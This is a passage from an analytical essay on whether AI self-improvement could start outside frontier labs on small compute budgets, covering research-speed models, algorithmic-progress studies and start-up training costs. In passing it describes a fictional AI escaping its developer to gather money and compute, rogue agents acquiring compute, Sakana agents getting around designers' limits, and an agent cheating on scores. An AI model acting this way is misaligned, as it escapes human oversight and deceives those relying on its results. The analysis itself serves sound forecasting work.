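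Ball opposes a complete ban, which he thinks would drive agents into crime. He would give each agent a permanent identifier, so that lawful agents could do business and authorities could freeze the assets of criminal ones. He would also bar anonymous accounts from large-scale compute. These rules would hinder a rogue agent, but they would give a law-abiding self-sovereign agent a recognised identity, which is one of the things it lacks when it tries to buy compute today.

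Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a darker version of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from the company that trained it, acquires money and computers, and gets people to work for it. They present the story as one illustration of how things might go. Sable starts with weights that a well-funded company paid to train, and it is clever enough that lack of money barely slows it down. People in the 2024 debate disagreed about whether AIs of roughly human ability, which would come first, could acquire resources. Few of them would have denied that an AI like Sable could.

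### A much more efficient kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thinks budgets may not matter. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a small group will build superintelligence with very little compute and almost no warning. He expects it to use a learning algorithm similar to the one in the human brain, and he does not think large language models will ever get that far.

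His argument starts from the fact that the brain exists. Humans invented farming, science and rockets, all with essentially the same brain. He also thinks the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. The cortex, which he considers the main source of human intelligence, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he interprets it as one learning algorithm repeated many times. Nobody knows yet how that algorithm works, but he argues that once somebody finds out, today's relationship between compute and ability will no longer apply.

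Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could run on something like one gaming GPU, and could be trained on it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that period, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $44,000 at the prices used earlier. In practice, he expects researchers to use ten or so H100 chips for perhaps a couple of weeks, which would cost less than $7,000. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence.

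He also expects that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take only zero to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Self-improvement plays only a small part in Byrnes's forecast, because he thinks that by the time an AI of this kind could do excellent AI research, it would already be so powerful that further rounds of self-improvement would hardly matter. If he is right, premise 1 is wrong, but the first such AI would come from human researchers with a good idea and would not require an AI that funds itself.

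The main objection is that people with big computers would still get there first. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in reply that early versions of any new method are inefficient, and that people with large clusters can get an inefficient version to work before anyone else can. He expects someone with a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from the idea to today's models took years. He also expects developers to combine early versions of the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual and keep the labs involved.

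Byrnes answers that language models could already do anything a half-finished version could do, and do it better, so few people would pay attention until it was almost complete. That could explain why a frontier lab might miss the discovery, but it is a less convincing reason to expect a small group to stay ahead, because the labs could copy a published method and run it on vastly more chips. Even if the labs overtook the discoverer within weeks, a take-off that began elsewhere would still refute the claim that it can only begin in a frontier lab.

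Another commenter questioned whether a gaming GPU would be enough. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If a model stored each connection as a single one-byte weight, it would take up 100 terabytes, more than 3,000 times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Treating a connection as one weight is crude, but Byrnes's estimate does require the brain's algorithm to fit in far less memory.

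Byrnes also thinks language models will remain aids, like search engines and programming tools, and will never work like independent researchers. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models is some evidence against this, because its agents did better than two human researchers, although people had set the problem. If language models do become good researchers, a lab that can run thousands of them has a better chance than an outsider of finding the new algorithm first.

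Byrnes looked for historical support in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, written in February 2026. He believes that when people try a new approach in machine learning, they quickly get close to the most it can do with the data and hardware they have. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while training a model with nanochat costs $73. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this 600-fold difference, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8.

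He acknowledges that this kind of analogy is not strong evidence and that he has no experience of training language models. If he is right about the past, it is bad news for outsiders who stick with language models, because most of the savings in his example came from hardware and data. Better algorithms alone made training only five times cheaper in seven years. His fear of a cheap take-off depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

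### Sakana's bet on modest compute

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, thinks developers outside the frontier labs can achieve recursive self-improvement with existing methods. In 2026 it opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* describes as a possible way past the competition for ever more chips. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out a four-phase plan. The company will first build models designed from the start to work as agents. Those models will then carry out scientific research from beginning to end. In the third phase, agents will write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. Finally, countries and institutions that could never afford the largest clusters will build their own advanced AI.

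Sakana believes all this is possible on "modest, sample-efficient compute", meaning that its systems should learn a lot from each attempt. It compares Japan's position in AI with the country's earlier success in manufacturing, which it credits to continuous improvement under tight limits. But "modest" is relative, because Sakana describes Japan's compute as large by world standards and small only beside that of the biggest cloud companies. An AI acting alone could not expect to have a national computing budget, so even if Sakana fully succeeded, its work would mainly help governments and well-funded companies.

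Sakana has some impressive results to build on. Its Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, raised its score on a software-engineering benchmark by 30 percentage points. In the LLM-Squared project, a language model invented a new method of post-training. ShinkaEvolve, which searches for better programs, solved a difficult optimisation problem after trying only 150 candidates. Another Sakana agent, ALE-Agent, finished first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. Sakana says the agent won by learning from its failures and "not by burning more inference", but the same announcement credits "massive inference-time scaling", which means letting a model compute for much longer on each problem.

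Most of these results come from changing scaffolds or searching for programs, which are forms of self-improvement that take little compute. The new post-training method is closer to what Sakana needs, but it is one discovery, and the third phase requires a series of them. Sample efficiency also means something different in that phase, because trying 150 short programs costs very little, while 150 attempts would cost about $330 million if each were a pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP. Sakana would have to test most of its ideas on much smaller models and hope that the results held at full size.

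Sakana's own experience gives some reason for doubt. It reports that some self-modifications passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and that some agents found ways around the limits their designers had set. It calls such failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. More realistic tests would catch some of them, but such tests usually cost more to run.

heise online's *AIs that program themselves* doubts that self-improvement can make up for the advantage of very large data centres. Sakana plans to publish its work openly, so the labs could use whatever it discovers and run it on more chips. Research on where past efficiency gains came from makes this objection stronger. Earlier estimates suggested that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic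 Progress in AI*, removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold.

Much of the remainder comes from innovations that save more as training runs get larger. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same research group, these account for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade. A developer with little compute would therefore get only a small part of the benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the finding could support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

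Compute may also determine who makes the discovery. Until 2022, developers were making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long partly because it cost little until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took a series of very large runs. A laboratory with modest compute could have done careful small experiments for years without noticing it. By contrast, the transformer's inventors at Google trained the first ones on a single machine with eight chips, although the developers with the most compute have gained the most from it since.

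## How much compute a round of self-improvement takes

Premise 1 is hard to judge because AI agents could give an outsider a lot of research labour while it still has few chips. How much progress the outsider could make with that labour depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

### A formula for research speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

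Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress in AI research, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 for a frontier lab at the start, so other values are multiples of the lab's starting values. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). They are complements if ρ is below zero, so a shortage of either limits progress, and substitutes if ρ is above zero, so plenty of one can make up for very little of the other.

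Forethought sets α at 0.5 and examines an objection from Epoch AI, which took ρ = −0.4 from a 2014 study of US manufacturing. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves only the compute term:

highest speed = (0.5 × 1^−0.4)^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^−2.5 ≈ 5.7

Unlimited AI labour would therefore make the lab's research at most 5.7 times faster. Ten times the labour would make it 2.4 times faster, a hundred times the labour 3.9 times, and a thousand times the labour 4.9 times.

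An outsider with 1% of the lab's compute has K = 0.01:

highest speed = (0.5 × 0.01^−0.4)^−2.5 ≈ 0.057

The outsider never exceeds 5.7% of the lab's starting speed, however many agents it runs. At that rate, it would need almost 18 years to make the progress the lab would make in one year at its starting speed.

The result changes completely if compute and labour are good substitutes. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ.

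| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Lab's highest speed | Highest speed with 1% of the lab's compute | Labour an outsider with 1% of the compute needs to match the lab's starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.02 | No amount is enough |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.057 | No amount is enough |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.32 | No amount is enough |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 10 | About 6,600 times the lab's |
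| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit | 100 times the lab's |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | No limit | No limit | 3 times the lab's |

An outsider with 1% of the compute could exceed the lab's starting speed only if ρ is above about −0.15. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research resembles those industries, the outsider could at best match that speed. Forethought's own best guess for AI research is between −0.2 and 0, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

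The table doesn't count the chips needed to run AI labour. An outsider with the same models as the lab and 1% of its chips would have about 1% of its AI labour as well as 1% of its research compute. The formula then gives the outsider 1% of the lab's speed, whatever the value of ρ. Being able to substitute labour for compute easily helps an outsider only if it can get labour without using its own chips, for example by hiring people, or if its models need much less compute to run than the lab's.

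However, progress might fall less steeply than research effort. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, so 1% of the effort can produce more than 1% of the results. If progress grew with the square root of effort, an outsider with 1% of the lab's effort would progress at 10% of the lab's speed. An outsider that starts far behind the frontier also has easier discoveries to make, many of which others have already published.

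### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. Their method relies on changes in relative prices. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, then compute can probably do some of the work of staff.

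The first specification uses research compute and labour as inputs and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means they are strong substitutes. The second replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. The estimate is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the theory does not allow negative values. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

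The two answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As FLOPs became much cheaper, the labs bought far more of them per employee, so in the first specification companies replace labor with compute. Experiments became more expensive because the labs' models grew so quickly, but the labs did not respond by relying more on staff. In the second specification, companies therefore keep paying more for experiments, which they apparently could not do without.

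The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They based that ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and later estimates put the share of experiments and other research far higher. The error doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

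Even under the second specification, an outsider may not need as much compute as a lab, because what counts as a near-frontier experiment depends on the size of the developer's own models. An outsider with 1% of a lab's research compute, training models with 1% of the lab's training compute, could run just as many experiments near its own frontier. It could then improve its small models as fast as the lab improves its large ones, if small models have as much to gain from better algorithms.

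Whitfill and Wu also worked out when automated research would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of hardware. One parameter, φ, describes whether earlier discoveries make proportional improvements easier to find (φ above 1) or harder (φ below 1). Another, λ, describes how much a given increase in effort adds to progress:

- If compute and labour are complements, research keeps accelerating only if φ > 1.
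- If they are substitutes, it keeps accelerating if φ + λ > 1.

Neither condition depends on the amount of compute. If compute and research labour are substitutes and the second condition holds, a small developer with automated researchers would also take off, but later than a large one. If they are complements, research on fixed hardware probably slows down for everyone, because preventing this would require φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The labs can avoid the slowdown by buying more chips every year. On this model, an outsider's greatest disadvantage would be that its compute does not grow.

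### Why the bottleneck may be looser

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, which a workforce of fast AI researchers might do in days.

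Forethought thinks these ceilings are too low. At ρ = −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop the unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. Forethought therefore finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, though this is a judgement informed by conversations with people in the field, not a measurement.

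Forethought also argues that algorithmic progress depends on experiments rather than on compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as models grow. But over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

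The argument most favorable to outsiders is that there are several ways to improve AI, including better scaffolds, better data and extrapolation from small experiments, and a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. But frontier labs could use the same methods, so an outsider might keep improving its AI without getting any closer to the frontier.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

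### Whether small discoveries grow up

An outsider has to do most of its research on small models. Small experiments can find useful improvements with little compute if those improvements work equally well at every size. But if the best improvements help only large models, an outsider could miss them, or find them and gain little from using them on small models.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute before they help much. His team at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Combining three that help at any scale made training about 3.5 times more efficient. Estimates of the gain from the transformer are 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He suggests that advances that depend on compute may account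 for 99% of historical gains. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It came out in 2019 and made little difference to the small models of the time, but became important as models grew.

Josephson's classification relies partly on reading the literature, since his team did not test each advance at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues ran such a test on the transformer, comparing it with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The smaller changes they tested gave about the same proportional benefit at every size, so an outsider gets their full value. But in one test, multiplying the separate gains of all the changes, including the switch to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, while the actual improvement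 from combining them was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress since 2012 made training about 3,360 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the larger gain, measured logarithmically. The larger figure is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. Better tuning of the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap between it and the transformer.

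An outsider could still afford the "large" budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $29,000 at the rental prices used earlier. A student with a single graphics card would miss most of the benefit, but a modestly funded start-up would get much of it. The start-up's disadvantage against a lab depends on the further gains between its own scale and the frontier, and nobody outside the labs has good measurements of those.

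Finding a new method can also take much less compute than using it at full scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Together, all the models in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost less than $100 to rent today. Nine of the 36 innovations required a negligible number of operations, usually because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, which could be shown without a full training run. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could still have developed about half of the innovations.

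These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and later tests at full scale. The omissions matter little for the transformer, whose compute would have cost about $9,000 at today's prices even with a hundred failures of the same size for every success. But the compute required has grown about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $2.2 million. A hundred failures per success would then cost $220 million. His data come from years when leading developers had plenty of compute, and he notes that researchers with less would probably run smaller experiments and look for different kinds of innovation.

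The labs' small experiments may also be larger than the term suggests. Josephson accepts Forethought's point that progress continued while near-frontier runs became scarcer, but he thinks the labs learned what they needed from mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. Renting a hundred H100s for a week costs about $34,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. An outsider might pay for a few such tests, but a lab can run them all the time and abandon the ones that fail.

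A reason for more optimism about outsiders comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start with an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only to developers with enough compute to exploit them:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms no longer raise capability, which stays at T². A developer with a hundredth of the compute would therefore have a ceiling ten thousand times lower on this scale. But the paper points out that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because they kept building larger models. Labs with growing budgets have little reason to look for methods that suit small models, while researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong one, and academic groups already do this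 to some extent. The historical record might therefore underestimate what an outsider could find by putting a large amount of AI labour into the search. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has tried it on a large scale.

### When improvement sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without any growth in human labour or training compute. A better algorithm produces a more capable AI, which helps researchers find the next algorithm. Meanwhile, the easiest ideas run out. Progress accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

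return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first quantity, the growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth in research inputs, at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale for comparing models, and estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For self-improvement to sustain itself, the second quantity, the gain in research productivity from each extra point, has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, each point makes research about 15% more productive, so seven points nearly triple research effort, which is about what the next tripling of efficiency requires.

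The current productivity gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that its models made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They also believe the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold might not be far away. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration very loose. They do not find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

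Like Whitfill and Wu's conditions, this one sets no minimum amount of compute. But its numbers come from the frontier, and small developers may face a higher threshold. The paper cites an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If algorithms for small models improve 1.5-fold for the same tripling of effort, the return to research falls from 1 to about 0.37. If nothing else changed, each point of capability would then have to make research about 42% more productive, instead of 15%. This rough calculation shows how slower algorithmic progress at small scale could weaken the feedback for an outsider, even when its AI researchers are as good as a lab's.

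An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part came to need almost no compute, the whole process would become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have limits of their own. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" where computers can check results cheaply, which is also where outsiders can most easily afford to work.

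*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, and acceleration is more likely in that model when AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produce explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances fast enough. The extra output in the model pays for further research, so the result does not show that one small group could start the process on a fixed budget. An AI that sold its own work and bought chips with the proceeds would create a smaller version of the same loop.

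### What small budgets have bought

Cheap experiments can test part of premise 1 directly. In one of the cheapest, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model diagnosed its own mistakes on practice math problems, changed some of its weights, and tested the result. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one GPU, which would cost perhaps $10 or $20 to rent.

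The model improved itself by changing its existing weights, but the process was less recursive than it might appear. Every session began with the original weights, so the improved model never made the next improvement, whereas in *Recursive Self-Editing* it did. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. The successful edits also reduced a fault in which the model ran out of space before giving an answer, in one example after repeating the same sentence 549 times. Removing a fault like this is useful, but it can be done only once.

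In the eight-day scaffold experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, the fixed budget covered both the agent's model fees and the cost of running its code, so better scores had to come from better use of the money. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the company's human-built agent. One improvement was to read a summary of its history at every step instead of the whole history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments. On a separate set of tasks, the share in which the agent cheated, by raising its score without a matching real improvement, fell from 55% to 32%.

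Gains became less frequent as the run went on, and none of the last 14 proposals beat the best earlier version. The later runs that compared an improved agent with the human-built one as editor started from the version accepted at step 47 and continued for 50 more steps. With either editor, the average score ended at about 0.78, close to the original run's 0.778. Measurement noise makes this hard to interpret, but it is what one would expect if scaffold changes were approaching a limit set by the underlying model, which stayed the same throughout. Getting past such a limit would take a better model.

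Agents can soon stop benefiting from a larger budget. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns held up better as spending rose. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within easy reach. The agents were improving a training program rather than themselves, but a self-improving system would have to keep doing this kind of work.

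*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether good judgement can replace compute. It uses eight new AI research tasks, including choosing pretraining data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt was allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding AI and the same limits. *TasteVal* compares the AI's results with the best human attempt on each task.

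Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The compute efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An outsider with access to such a model can therefore learn considerably more from a small stock of chips than a year ago.

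The final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models are getting much faster at reaching a good result, but their progress beyond it is far slower. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no truly new components. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The human experts did not invent anything either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks measure research skill rather than recursive self-improvement, since the models being tested never change.

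Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which better judgement makes each experiment more productive. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. An AI acting alone would have no human researchers to pay, so it might meet this condition sooner than a company. But Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that skill on one chip improves at the same rate as skill in frontier research.

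In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn substituted labour for compute by making Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments. It reached the same results with about 1.4 times less chip time, although the difference could be due to chance. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and saved about $30 of chip time on one H100. If the same thinking cut chip time by the same proportion in an experiment on a hundred H100s, it would save about $3,000, so replacing compute with labour might pay best in the larger experiments that few outsiders can afford.

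## What a capable model costs to train outside the largest labs

Few outsiders could afford experiments on the scale of a frontier lab's, but several have trained whole models. In the autumn of 2026, four start-ups published accounts of how they trained theirs, and three gave the cost. If premise 2 is right, a group with a small fraction of a frontier lab's resources should not be able to train a model close to the frontier.

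### The bill for Ripple

Ricursive Intelligence (a different company from Recursive Superintelligence) uses AI to design chips. In November 2026 it released Ripple-65B Preview, an open-weight model with 65 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test in which an agent does programming and system tasks by typing commands. In *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, the company puts the full cost of research and development at $32 million.

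A rule of thumb gives the compute for the final pretraining run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens = 6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10^24

For each token, the chips do about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Ricursive reports 40% utilisation, which is better than the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume. On H100 chips, that gives:

GPU-hours ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 million

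About 1,500 chips could do this in 90 days. At the $2 an hour used earlier, the run would cost $6.6 million.

Other developers' costs in 2026 give a range around that figure. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that rented eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, for 43 hours at about $2.90 per chip-hour. That comes to $0.66 million per 10^24 FLOP, and at that rate Ripple's run would cost about $3 million. But Vergnes used a single machine, which avoided the losses from linking hundreds of them. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a cost of about $4 million for a run of 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, Ripple's run would cost about $11.5 million.

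The final pretraining run therefore accounts for between a tenth and just over a third of the $32 million. The rest, at least $20 million, paid for small test models, experiments with the mix of data, evaluation, debugging, synthetic data and post-training. Ricursive does not say whether this amount also includes salaries. The proportions resemble Denain and Wu's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, so a start-up that could read other developers' papers still spent most of its money working out what to run.

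Ricursive spent some of that money on test models. By its account, it started from the Olmo 3 ladder, a published series of small models, and changed one thing at a time. One change made no difference in the smallest models but began to help at 4 billion weights. Another looked good in the smallest models but failed at 4 billion, so Ricursive dropped it. Together, the changes let a model of that size reach the same accuracy on code with up to 16 times less compute. Part of this gain came from putting much more code in the training data, and that part would not apply to a general model. Vergnes's model, which cost $998, is about the same size as the 4-billion-weight test models. A hundred tests at that price would cost about $100,000, which many outsiders could afford.

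The company also says that Ripple cost a tenth as much as the previous American open-weight leader on this test, Reflection AI's Beam, which scored 80.1. That comparison is rough, because Ricursive appears to have multiplied Reflection's reported $150 million a month by the two months that Beam's training took. The resulting figure leaves out whatever Reflection spent on earlier experiments, but it may also overstate the cost of the training itself, because it assumes that all the rented chips were working on Beam.

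Ripple is a specialized model. It trails Inkling 2 Small on other benchmarks, according to Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), an automated French summary of reporting by The Decoder. Thinking Machines Lab, a better-funded start-up, released Inkling 2 Small the same week.

Ripple was not an especially small run, either. It has far fewer weights than Beam or Inkling, but it uses all 65 billion of them on every token, whereas those models have a mixture-of-experts design that uses only some. The table compares Ripple's compute with figures that Magic compiled for other open-weight models. The last column gives the cost of each run, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

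| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | Price of the final pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 | $3.6 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4.1 million |
| Ripple-65B | 65 billion | 12 trillion | 4.7 × 10^24 | $6.6 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | $9.3 million |
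| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $13.6 million |

The real runs probably cost more, since mixture-of-experts models seldom reach 40% utilisation. Even at twice these prices, the final run for a leading open-weight model would cost less than $30 million. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as Ripple's.

### One researcher and a team of agents

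Mirendil, one of the start-ups Clark mentioned, has tried to reduce the number of people needed to train a model. In October 2026 it announced that one researcher working with AI agents had pretrained a coding model in three and a half months, starting from an empty code repository, for less than $10 million. *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* ("What? One person can train a large model?"; iFeng, 2026) reports that this sum covered the agents' usage fees, data processing and all the experiments. The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion weights.

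Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and traced the faults. The researcher decided which ideas to try and which results to trust, and stepped in at critical points. Mirendil tested how well the model predicts code from seven repositories that were not in its training data. On average, the model ranked second, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of the pretrained versions of Nemotron and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Yang Liang (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* ("Mirendil shows that large-scale pretraining no longer needs a huge team").

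Predicting code well is a good sign, but Mirendil had not started post-training, so nobody knows how its model would do on a test like TerminalBench. Mirendil's $10 million also paid for less than Ricursive's $32 million, which produced Ripple, a finished model that can work as an agent.

Mirendil says that Mirendil-Base is not a case of fully autonomous self-improvement. It thinks the main constraint on AI development is shifting from skilled staff to compute, data and the researcher's judgement. This is much the same point as Brundage's "compute in a trench coat", and it supports premise 1 at least as much as it undermines premise 2. iFeng concluded that the barrier had hardly come down.

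Developers outside the largest labs can also have substantial funding and frontier-lab experience. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) puts the company's announced funding at $1.2 billion. Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, helped lead a team at Anthropic that aimed to build an AI scientist, and another founder, Harsh Mehta, started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research.

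### Ten times more from each FLOP

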